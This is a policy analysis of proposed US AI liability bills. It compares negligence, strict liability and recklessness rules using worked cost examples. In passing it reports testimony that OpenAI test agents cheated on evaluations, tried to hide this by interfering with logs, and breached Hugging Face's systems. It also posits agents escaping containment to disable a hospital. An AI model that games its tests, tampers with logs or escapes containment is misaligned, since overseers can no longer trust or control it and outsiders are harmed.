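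Finally, a system that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favor. This provision would matter more as legislatures pass more AI safety rules, since each would give claimants another way to establish a defect.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant has to prove that the developer was careless about instructions or warnings, and that it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. A warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it and an ordinary user could understand it. Developers need not warn about open and obvious risks.

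For users under 18, the bill presumes that a risk is not open and obvious. Barnes & Thornburg tell clients that developers cannot use the open-and-obvious defense against minors at all. But a party can normally rebut a presumption with evidence, so a developer could try to show that a particular danger was plain even to a 17-year-old.

A developer would be liable for **breach of express warranty** if it made a material factual statement or promise about the system, the system did not live up to it, and someone was harmed as a result. The developer need not have been careless. For example, if a company advertises that its tutoring bot never discusses sex with children, and the bot does, the company has broken its warranty. The claim might also cover statements in model cards, such as a statement that a model refuses a certain kind of request. Developers could respond by publishing less about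 their models, which would reduce the transparency that other bills are meant to increase.

The last claim, **strict liability**, covers a system that was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer would be liable even if it had exercised "all possible care" and the injured person had never bought anything from it. Foreseeable misuse would not defeat the claim, but the developer would not be liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification.

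It is unclear how much the strict liability claim adds. As written, the bill requires claimants to show an alternative design only for the negligence-based design claim, so a claimant who could not do so might sue over the same design under strict liability. The strict liability wording comes from a 1965 American Law Institute rule. Many courts applied that rule by asking what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is the test the Raines use against OpenAI. If federal judges adopted that test, most claimants would probably choose strict liability and the alternative-design requirement would matter much less.

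Judges could instead limit the strict claim to something like manufacturing defects, for which the bill has no separate claim. The claim would then help few people, because faulty copies of a program are much rarer than faulty designs. The underlying problem, as Lanphear points out, is that the bill puts all types of defect in one category without explaining what makes software defective, whereas most states distinguish between types when they apply strict liability.

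### A companion chatbot without a crisis safeguard

Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot for teenagers. A 15-year-old boy tells it over several evenings that he plans to kill himself. The chatbot, playing a character, responds sympathetically but never stops the role-play or mentions getting help. The boy then seriously injures himself. A filter that detected such messages, stopped the role-play and displayed a crisis hotline number would have cost the company $200,000 a year.

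The boy's lawyers would first have to show that the risk was foreseeable when the company released the chatbot. After the lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI, this should be easy.

They would then have to show that the filter was a reasonable alternative. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, connects this test to Learned Hand's formula, with the cost of safeguards such as content filters as the burden. Suppose the company's records show that 20 users a year seriously injure themselves after conversations that the filter would have caught, and tests suggest that it would prevent one in ten of these injuries. If an average injury costs $1 million, the comparison is

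$200,000 < 2 × $1,000,000

The company might object that the filter would also interrupt users who were only writing dark fiction. Even if that loss of usefulness were worth $300,000 a year, the total burden would be $500,000, far below the $2 million in injuries prevented. A jury could readily find that a chatbot for teenagers was not reasonably safe without the filter.

Causation is much harder to prove. The filter would prevent one injury in ten, but the boy must show that it would more likely than not have prevented his own. The statistics that show the design was defective therefore suggest that he would probably have been hurt anyway. He would need evidence about himself, such as an earlier crisis in which he called a hotline after another app displayed its number.

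His lawyers could instead propose a stronger safeguard that ended the conversation and alerted a parent. If that safeguard would have prevented six in ten injuries, causation would be easier to prove. But the company could argue that it was unreasonable because it would cost more and some teenagers would stop confiding in anyone if the app might tell their parents. The choice between a cheaper safeguard and a more effective one could decide a case like Raine, where OpenAI relies on the many times ChatGPT suggested getting help. A developer that already has a safeguard may still be liable, because *Operational Agency* treats easily bypassed safeguards as an unreasonable design when sturdier ones were feasible.

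The boy might also avoid the cost comparison. California's law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a court treated that law as an applicable safety statute, a chatbot without a protocol would automatically be defective. The bill does not specify whether state statutes count. He would have to prove causation either way.

### When a deployer pays

The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others, so the term includes ordinary users as well as businesses.

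A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it in a way contrary to its intended use. A modification is substantial if it deliberately changes what the system is for or how it works, and the developer neither authorized it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Disabling a tutoring bot's safety filter to make it more entertaining might qualify, but only adding a filter would not. If the developer never specified an intended use, a court would infer one from the target market and how the system was distributed.

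These rules handle some difficult cases about agents fairly well. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network is misusing it, while the Australian gym customer, who asked for an ordinary booking, is not. But the rules don't cover deployers who are merely careless. An airline that gives a rebooking agent far more access than it needs has neither modified the agent nor deliberately misused it, so a hotel that lost bookings would have to sue the airline under state negligence law.

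Claimants can sue a deployer alongside the developer, but the deployer can then ask to be dismissed from the case. The court must agree if the developer is also a defendant, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay, and if the deployer did not modify or misuse the system. A bank that licensed a chatbot and used it as intended would normally be dismissed.

If the developer were bankrupt, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the bank could be liable to the same extent as the developer, even if the bank had done nothing wrong. It could seek reimbursement from the developer, including its legal fees, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worthless. This rule would protect victims and give businesses a reason to buy from developers with money and a presence in the United States. It would also make it harder for startups to sell to cautious customers.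 Read literally, the bill could even make someone who runs a foreign open model at home liable for its defects, because individual users are deployers.

When two parties are both at fault, the AI LEAD Act would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is contradictory, because joint and several liability can make a defendant pay for more than its own portion. Congress would need to choose between joint and several liability and limiting each party's liability to its own portion.

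### Contracts, courts and deadlines

Developers could not use contracts to escape these rules. Under the bill, their contracts with deployers and the terms that users accept could not waive rights, unreasonably limit liability, or bar a "forum or procedure". Courts could not enforce such terms, and including them would be a ground for a lawsuit.

The ban appears to cover clauses that send disputes to private arbitration or rule out class actions, since both keep people from using a court procedure. Companies would probably contest this reading, because the AI LEAD Act never uses the word "arbitration". The Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to find that a later statute overrides it without clear language.

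The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. They could seek compensation, orders to stop harmful conduct, and reasonable attorney fees, which American plaintiffs usually pay themselves even when they win. The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties, though the bill sets no amount.

The section of the bill that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, not companies, even though the sections on liability refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and the definition of a claimant includes corporations. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. Unless the sponsors change the wording, Hugging Face might have no claim under the bill. It would also have trouble because the main claims depend on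 a defect at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI never distributed its prototype.

Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The four years would not run while they were under 18 or unable to make legal decisions because of a mental illness or intellectual disability. A child harmed at 13 could therefore sue until age 22.

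The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could provide stronger protections. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes the provision the same way. A plaintiff in Florida or California could keep existing state claims and add a federal one.

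Before making an AI system available in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. The attorney general would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop any developer without one from deploying its systems. Victims could then sue without the slow process of serving papers abroad, but they might still be unable to collect any money if they won.

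The effective date may be the most contested of these provisions. The bill would cover any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred before it. The families already suing OpenAI would stay under state law unless they managed to refile, but others could bring federal claims over deaths from years earlier, within the four-year limit. Barnes & Thornburg warns of due process and fairness problems, because a company cannot go back and redesign a product to meet a new standard.

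The Supreme Court has often accepted retroactive civil laws. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), it let Congress require coal companies to pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it blocked payments by a company that had stopped mining coal decades earlier. AI developers look more like the companies in *Turner Elkhorn*, because the harms are recent and the developers already faced tort suits over them.

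### Objections to the bill

Critics of the bill's broad definition of AI have a good point. Durbin and Hawley were worried about chatbots, but their text covers sales forecasting tools and probably most other software. Supporters can answer that a definition creates no liability by itself, since a claimant must still prove something like a defect or a broken promise, and that a narrow definition would encourage companies to argue that their products fall outside it. Even so, the bill would change the law for ordinary software companies unrelated to its purpose, and a foreign firm would have to appoint an agent even if its product was harmless. Deleting the phrase about other computational methods would solve much of the problem.

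The objection that a trained model has no design in the usual sense is harder to answer. Engineers choose a car's brakes, but a model's tendency to encourage a delusion emerges from training on large amounts of data, without anyone writing a rule for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) asks how design-defect law can work when nobody can identify the fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

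The AI LEAD Act defines "design" to include the selection of training data, fine-tuning, testing and auditing, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A claimant can therefore criticize what the developer did without explaining what happened inside the model. This works well when the complaint is about a missing filter, because an expert can add one to the system and test it. But if the complaint is that the model is too flattering, an expert might have to retrain it to show that a different training method would have avoided the harm. Few plaintiffs could afford that, and it would require the developer's data, which the bill gives them no way to obtain beyond ordinary discovery.

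A related objection is that AI systems change after release, while the bill generally judges a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* gives the example of a chatbot that is safe at launch and becomes harmful after taking in new data. For most chatbots this is less serious than it sounds, because developers usually decide when to update their models, and a court could treat each update as a new distribution. A chatbot that remembers its users is a harder case, because its behavior toward one person can drift over months without any update. The claimant could still argue that the memory feature was a defect from the beginning.

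Some of the harms are also vague. Lanphear asks what "behavioral distortion" is and how anyone would prove it, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) lists emotional distress and distorted behavior among the harms for which developers would be newly liable. The bill requires the distortion to be highly offensive to a reasonable person, a standard also used in privacy law. This would exclude trivial complaints, such as spending too long on an app, but developers would not know in advance which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. Since the bill separately covers mental anguish and financial loss, its sponsors could drop behavioral distortion without leaving many victims uncovered.

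Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects more generally that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools and that America would fall behind in AI. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* similarly criticizes the "sweeping liability" in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, which has comparable rules. Hawley replied, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and AI should be no different. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project added that the threat of liability makes companies consider safety throughout development. She and several of the bill's other endorsers represent people who bring such suits or the lawyers who file them. These endorsers include the Social Media Victims Law Center and the American Association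 for Justice, a trial lawyers' group.

Europe offers some evidence that product liability need not drive AI companies away, though it is too early to tell. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI, and lets victims claim compensation for defects without proving fault. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. American developers that sell in Europe will therefore have to prepare for strict liability anyway. The AI LEAD Act goes further in some respects. Breaking a safety rule would establish a defect under the Act, whereas Lanphear notes that it only creates a presumption of one under the directive.

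The AI company Bria also endorsed the bill. Its strategy chief, Vered Horesh, praised it for going beyond punishment by setting clear standards for responsible development, but the bill contains no such standards. Liability would depend on what was reasonable, and a developer would learn what that meant from a jury after somebody was hurt. The bill is also less likely to bring the predictability promised in its findings because states could still impose stricter rules. A federal minimum would mainly help people in states with weak protection, while companies would still have to follow different laws across the country.

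### What happened to the bill

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin and Hawley introduced it, and apparently got no further. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026 and showed no House version. Hawley's GUARD Act, by contrast, passed the same committee in April.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, cosponsored the bill on 18 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. One version of PolicyRisk's page shows Blackburn joining a day later, while another omits her. She probably did join, because the American Institute of Physics page *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists two Republican cosponsors, and Hawley is only one. In December 2025, Lanphear had predicted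 that the bill was unlikely to pass in its existing form. She added that a federal product liability law would apparently be unprecedented, and that a filibuster had blocked an attempt in the 1980s.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it. Durbin cannot do so because he is retiring, as CBS News' *Sen. Dick Durbin looks back on career ahead of retirement* reported. Nobody appears to have announced that they will take over as lead sponsor.

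Hawley is the obvious candidate, since he has been on the bill from the beginning and was still calling AI agents a product at his September 2026 hearing. But he will be in the minority, and Roll Call described his support for new AI rules as at odds with much of his party. A Democratic partner would make it easier to get the bill a hearing. Welch is the only other Democrat who has signed on, and he sits on the Judiciary Committee, so he would be a natural choice. He and Hawley would still need to persuade Democrats to take up this bill instead of Trahan's plan, which covers less but would apparently make it easier to win a case about an AI agent.

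## Negligence, recklessness or strict liability, and who should pay

A developer that took every reasonable precaution could still be liable under Trahan's draft, but apparently not under the Hawley-Murphy bill. Under the AI LEAD Act, liability would depend on which claim the injured person brings. The standard determines who bears the cost of an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. It also influences how much developers spend on safety and whether they start a risky project.

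### A $2 million precaution

Learned Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the relevant figure is the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a developer plans to test a hacking agent that has a 10 percent chance of escaping and doing $50 million of damage to outsiders. Better containment would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 4 percent:

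$2 million < (0.10 − 0.04) × $50 million = $3 million

The containment costs less than the harm it prevents, so a developer that does without it is negligent.

Even with the containment, a 4 percent chance of a $50 million loss remains, an expected loss of $2 million. Victims bear that loss under negligence, because the developer did everything the law required, while the developer bears it under strict liability. Both rules give the developer a reason to buy the containment. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $4 million with it ($2 million for the containment and $2 million in damages) and $5 million in damages without it.

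The two rules can lead a developer to different decisions about whether to run the project at all. Say the project is worth $3 million to the developer before it pays for containment. Under negligence, the developer spends $2 million on containment, keeps $1 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $2 million in damages and so lose $1 million overall, so it drops the project. If nobody else benefits from the project, dropping it is the better outcome, because the project would cost $4 million in all, including the expected harm, and produce $3 million. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in a 1980 article that negligence gives people a reason to be careful, while strict liability also gives them a reason to do less of the activity. A court could in theory hold that running the project at all was negligent, but courts mostly judge how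 a company carried out an activity.

Under recklessness, the result depends on what the developer knows. If its staff measured the 10 percent risk, a jury could find that the developer consciously disregarded it by skipping the containment. The developer would expect to pay $5 million in damages if it skipped the containment, so it buys it, as it would under negligence. If nobody measured the risk, the developer saves the $2 million and owes nothing after an escape.

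| Rule | Developer's expected cost | Expected loss left with victims | Developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability | $4 million | None | −$1 million, so it drops the project |
| Recklessness, risk known | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Recklessness, risk not known | None | $5 million | $3 million |

A recklessness rule can therefore discourage a developer from looking for risks, because a study that found one would oblige it to spend $2 million. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but generally only if the company already suspected the truth. Public incidents also reduce the problem. Elimu Kajunju's point to Johnson that companies can no longer plead ignorance is a weak argument about intent but a good one about recklessness.

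### When the developer cannot pay, or nobody finds it

These figures assume that the developer pays everything it owes. A startup with $10 million in assets cannot lose more than that. Without containment, it faces a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of $1 million. Containment costs twice as much, so the startup has no financial reason to buy it under any of the three rules. An escape would leave the victims with at least $40 million in uncompensated losses.

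In this example, a developer needs more than $20 million in assets before the containment pays for itself under negligence, and more than about $33 million under strict liability. The threshold is higher under strict liability because containment only reduces the developer's chance of having to pay, while under negligence it frees the developer from liability. A developer with $25 million would therefore be more careful under negligence than under strict liability.

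The same thing happens if victims often fail to find out whose agent harmed them. Suppose a developer expects to pay in only half of the cases where it is liable. Under negligence, it would expect to pay $2.5 million if it skipped the containment, so it spends the $2 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $2.5 million without the containment and $3 million with it, so it skips the containment.

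The odds of winning would probably differ between the two rules, though, because a victim suing for negligence also has to prove fault. If victims won 35 percent of the time under negligence and 80 percent of the time under strict liability, the developer would buy the containment only under strict liability. The case for strict liability as a way to make developers careful therefore depends heavily on how often claims fail because victims cannot prove fault. If victims mostly lose because they cannot identify the developer, better records would help them more than a stricter standard.

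Some of those records may be unreliable. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on their tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Their methods included trying to interfere with logs.

OpenAI or Google could pay a $50 million judgment, but no company could pay for the worst disasters that AI researchers worry about. As a partial solution, Gabriel Weil proposed in a 2024 article that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct risked a catastrophe too large to insure, so that the developer pays for the risk before any catastrophe happens. The Hawley-Murphy bill's criminal penalties give it an advantage over purely civil proposals, because an executive cannot avoid prison by letting the company go bankrupt.

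### Strict liability for the gravest harms

Paul Ohm's call for strict liability at the September hearing was probably narrower than Roll Call's brief account suggests. According to Liu, he urged lawmakers to consider it when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse wrote that it would also cover deployers, but only for death or serious physical injury connected to an AI-related cyber incident. These more detailed accounts disagree about infrastructure and deployers, but in both, strict liability applies only to grave harms.

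Ohm thinks existing law can be applied to AI companies, but he told Liu that it would first produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better. One suit over the breach shows how slowly court cases might answer the main questions. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if the group wins, the case might not establish how much care a developer owes to outsiders.

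If strict liability covered only grave harms, it would not help Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt. That may be why Ohm separately proposed a right to sue under the federal hacking law. People with physical injuries already have the easiest time recovering damages, but they too have to prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability would remove that requirement, which is the hardest part of their case.

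Mackenzie Arnold defended a similar limit in a statement on Senator Schumer's website, arguing that some harms are so egregious that those who create them should bear the cost by default. Arnold listed attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress has taken a similar approach to releases of hazardous chemicals. The comparison works best when developers handle a dangerous capability themselves, as in a hacking test. It is weaker when a criminal misuses a model sold for ordinary purposes, because a chemical leak does not normally require someone else to decide to cause harm.

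The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* turns this approach into a model bill for state legislatures. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives. Developers would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", and could not defend themselves by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill counts as catastrophic:

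- 100 or more deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

Anything smaller would stay under existing law. That includes the $50 million escape, unless it killed many people or disrupted infrastructure. Deaths can add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so a developer whose chatbot caused 100 separate suicides in a year would be strictly liable for them, while one whose chatbot caused 99 would not. Each family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, and might not know how many other deaths it had caused.

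Judges have traditionally applied strict liability to an activity if it remains highly dangerous even when everyone is careful and is not in common use. According to the bill's findings, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from frontier models. Painter's testimony gives this some support. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, far more than staff could have read as they arrived. But the breach is not good evidence that care would have failed, because OpenAI had received simpler warnings and resumed testing anyway.

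Whether frontier AI is in common use depends on how one describes the activity. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the models behind them. Ryan Calo predicted that courts won't impose strict liability on AI makers, because judges may see AI as socially useful. His prediction concerns current law, so it is not an objection to a statute that imposes strict liability. His reason is a better objection, because legislators may also see AI as socially useful.

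### The case for keeping negligence

A developer often cannot charge for all the good its work does. Suppose the project worth $3 million to the developer would also bring $2 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as companies that learn of a flaw in their software. The total benefit is $5 million and the total cost is $4 million, so the project is worth doing. Strict liability would still stop it, because the developer would pay the full $4 million and gain only $3 million. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead.

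This reasoning applies particularly well to safety tests, because their results can warn the whole industry. But strict liability can both discourage and encourage testing. A developer that skipped a hacking test to avoid liability for an accident during the test would release a model it understood less well, and it would be strictly liable for harm that customers' agents did with the model. If the company intends to release the model anyway, its liability after release may well be the larger risk.

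Calo also told Axios that negligence law can push companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. In a negligence trial, the court has to examine what the company did, so judgments and settlements can gradually show other companies what courts expect. Under strict liability, a court could order payment without saying which precautions were missing. But negligence requires jurors to decide what was reasonable before the industry has settled on any practice, and the developer usually knows much more than they do about which precautions were reasonable.

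Negligence also leaves potential victims with a reason to protect themselves. In Kurt Gaudette's example, an AI model guided an attacker targeting a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, according to Liu. If developers had to pay for every loss in full, other utilities might be slower to take that precaution, even though it costs almost nothing. A strict liability statute can avoid this by reducing damages for careless victims, so this is an argument for including that defense more than for rejecting strict liability.

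Congress could also keep negligence and make it easier to use. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm describes this as a move toward product liability, but as summarized it is closer to negligence. The main benefit to outsiders would be settling that developers owe them a duty. Policy analyst Dean Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way to govern AI. It combined this with transparency about frontier systems and a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary regulations. Transparency would help victims show what a developer knew, which matters more in negligence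 suits than in strict liability suits.

Under a negligence rule, someone harmed by a careful developer gets no compensation. Defenders of the rule can reply that the same is true of most accidents, and that potential victims, such as hospitals and shopkeepers, can buy insurance. But outsiders have little idea how likely an AI company's experiment is to go wrong, so they cannot easily tell how much insurance to buy.

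The standards can be combined. Americans for Responsible Innovation called for more work on mixing liability approaches to AI agents, and Ohm's proposal already combines standards, with strict liability for the gravest harms and ordinary tort law for the rest. A mixed system would cause disputes over which standard applies, for instance over whether an injury was serious enough for strict liability, but it would give victims of the gravest harms the protection of the stricter rule.

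### Judging the agent's conduct

Some scholars would focus on whether the AI agent behaved wrongfully rather than on how careful its developer was. To hold the people behind an agent vicariously liable, these scholars first have to explain how the agent can commit a tort.

A court could pretend that a human had done what the agent did. The Institute for Law & AI calls this the "Fictive Approach" and prefers to give AI agents actual legal duties. It argues that, in practice, treating an agent's actions as a person's may hide important differences between the two. For example, a person who downloads a thousand files from a public website might reasonably overlook a restriction on page 40 of the terms of use. An agent can read all the pages in seconds, so a court might expect more of it. If the agent had a legal duty and broke it, it would have committed a tort, and the person or company it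 was working for would pay.

In the $50 million example, this approach would work much like strict liability. Breaking into outsiders' computers would be a tort if a person did it, so the developer running the test would have to pay no matter how good its containment was. The two differ when an agent causes a loss without doing anything wrongful, as with the supplier's mislabeled files.

The employment analogy is less helpful when a customer runs the agent. An employer chooses, trains and supervises its staff. The Australian gym member chose the task, but he did not train the agent and could hardly supervise it. Treating him as the employer would expose an ordinary user to liability for a hack he did not ask for. Treating the developer as the employer would put the cost on the company better able to prevent the hack, but the analogy is imperfect because the developer did not assign the work.

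Both of the Future of Life Institute's model bills, by contrast, state that an AI model is not a legal person. The catastrophic-harm bill adds that a model cannot bear legal responsibility, presumably so that companies cannot blame the model. That concern does not really count against the scholars' proposal, because an agent could have duties without having rights or paying damages. But the catastrophic-harm bill's wording, if a state adopted it, would probably make it harder for a court to find that an agent had breached a duty.

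### Dividing the cost among developers, deployers and users

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. For AI, this is often the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is based on this reasoning. Its findings state that developers have nearly exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

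A deployer can sometimes prevent the same harm for much less than the developer. If an airline can spend $20,000 to change one permission and keep its AI booking agent out of other companies' records, making the developer spend $2 million on the same protection would be wasteful. A rule that always made the developer pay for the harm would also give the airline little reason to change the permission.

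The institute's two bills divide the cost differently. The product liability bill would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, and courts would consider the quality of the developer's testing, security and human controls in deciding whether the model was defective. If the model was defective, any developer, distributor or deployer whose own conduct was a proximate cause of the loss would be liable for all of it. They could then recover from one another in proportion to their contributions to the harm.

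The catastrophic-harm bill would make only frontier developers strictly liable. Everyone else would be exempt, including businesses that deploy a model, cloud providers, universities, and end users who interact with the model in the ordinary course. They could still face other claims. For example, a hospital could sue a business for negligently giving an agent too much access.

The best argument for shielding end users is that they cannot test a model, negotiate its terms or pay for a large accident, so making them liable would often do little to improve safety or compensate victims. But users choose what an agent does and which accounts it can open, and complete immunity would protect someone who ignored repeated warnings that an agent was entering other people's systems. Liability for recklessness, as in the Hawley-Murphy outline, or for intentional misuse, as in the AI LEAD Act, would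 avoid that result without penalizing ordinary mistakes. The institute's product liability bill is harsher on users than its catastrophic-harm bill because it counts anyone who uses a frontier model, even for personal purposes, as a deployer.

Senator Lummis's safe harbor, as PYMNTS described it, would protect developers when a licensed professional uses their product. The disclosure it requires in return could prevent some harm, since a doctor who knows a model performs badly on children can avoid using it for a child. But disclosure would not help a doctor recognize every wrong answer, and a patient harmed by one might have nobody to sue if the doctor had acted reasonably.

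Contracts can undo a legislature's division of liability. Both model bills would therefore void terms that require other companies to cover a developer's liability under the bills. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use such terms to pass the cost to businesses with little ability to test a model. That is a good reason to protect small businesses, but the ban would also apply to a bank that insisted on removing a safeguard and agreed to accept the risk. The developer could refuse the bank's request, charge more, or ask a court to assign the bank a larger share of the liability after an accident.

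Open models are harder to fit into any of these schemes. Under the catastrophic-harm bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or of a model derived from them, within five years. The product liability bill would keep the developer responsible after somebody fine-tunes the model, unless the developer proves that an unforeseeable change caused the harm. Supporters can point out that nobody can recall published weights, while a company that sells access can cut off a dangerous customer. But the publisher earns little or nothing from later uses, so five years of liability might end open releases by the few American companies able to make frontier models, while foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts kept releasing theirs. Arnold suggested either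 a duty to keep weights secure or strict liability for malicious uses of open or stolen weights.

### An agent disables a hospital

Hawley's example of serious harm was an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's ability to hack. An agent escapes and disables the network of a hospital that has never been the developer's customer. Repairs and lost revenue cost the hospital $40 million, and delayed treatment causes $10 million in injuries to patients.

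| | Is the developer liable if it was careful? | If it was careless? | If it was reckless? | Can the hospital recover its own losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law today | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| CLAIM Act draft | Apparently yes | Apparently yes | Apparently yes | Unknown |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | No | Unknown | Yes | Probably some of them |
| AI LEAD Act | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |

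Under current law, the patients could recover from a careless developer if they proved that the delays injured them. The economic loss rule would apply to the hospital's claim unless a court treated its disabled computers as damaged property. If the developer would have to pay only the patients' $10 million, skipping the $2 million containment would expose it to an expected cost of just $1 million, which weakens its incentive to be careful. A jury could find the developer negligent for leaving out the containment, but the developer would still save money on average.

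Strict liability would not solve this problem if the hospital still could not recover its losses. Going by the accounts of Stanciuc and Wu, Trahan's draft would make even a careful developer liable and help a third party like the hospital sue. It is unknown whether the draft covers an agent its developer is only testing, which financial losses count, and whether patients can recover for harm that reached them through the hospital.

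The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover this case because the agent hacked its way in. A careful developer would not be liable. Whether a developer that was careless but unaware of the danger would be liable depends on which account of the bill is right. It would not be liable under Hawley's outline of reckless design, but it would be under the test that 葉 describes, because it lacked reasonable safeguards and a company running a hacking test knows that its agent may be able to hack.

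Stanciuc describes the bill in a third way, as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That rule would be awkward to apply to a test of those skills, since limiting them would defeat the test's purpose. A court would probably have to ask whether the developer had limited which systems the agent could access.

The federal hacking law lets victims sue over certain harms, including interference with medical care. If the bill leaves that provision in place, the hospital could probably recover the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and revenue it lost because of the interruption. The patients might have to rely on state tort law, because the statute defines damage and loss in terms of data and computer systems. Prosecutors could also charge a reckless developer.

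The AI LEAD Act has the broadest definition of harm of the three but is the least useful here. Its main claims require a sale or distribution, and neither has happened. The result might change if the same model were already on sale, but the claimants would have to show that the version on sale was defective, when the developer had switched off the safeguards only for the test. The hospital, like Hugging Face, might also be unable to sue because it is not an individual. The sponsors could close both gaps by letting organizations sue and covering systems that a developer runs itself.

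## How AI companies, insurers and the Trump administration responded

AI companies and the administration stated most of their positions on liability before the election, and those positions were about other proposals. The Reuters story on the Democrats' plans, which Claims Journal carried on 6 November, quoted no AI company or trade group. Investors reacted to the election result on 5 November, mostly for reasons unrelated to liability.

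### The fall in technology shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on Thursday 5 November, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the index's biggest companies, fell 6.4 percent and lost $2.5 trillion in value. Nam (2026), in *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout*, gave a lower figure for the loss and attributed it to fear that Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centers.

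Investors seem to have worried most about data centers. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist at JonesTrading, said the main theme was a slowdown in building them, especially because Democrats had also won many governorships. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the US capacity expected to open in 2028. AI shares had already been falling for weeks. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data-center companies to raise money, and investors doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off.

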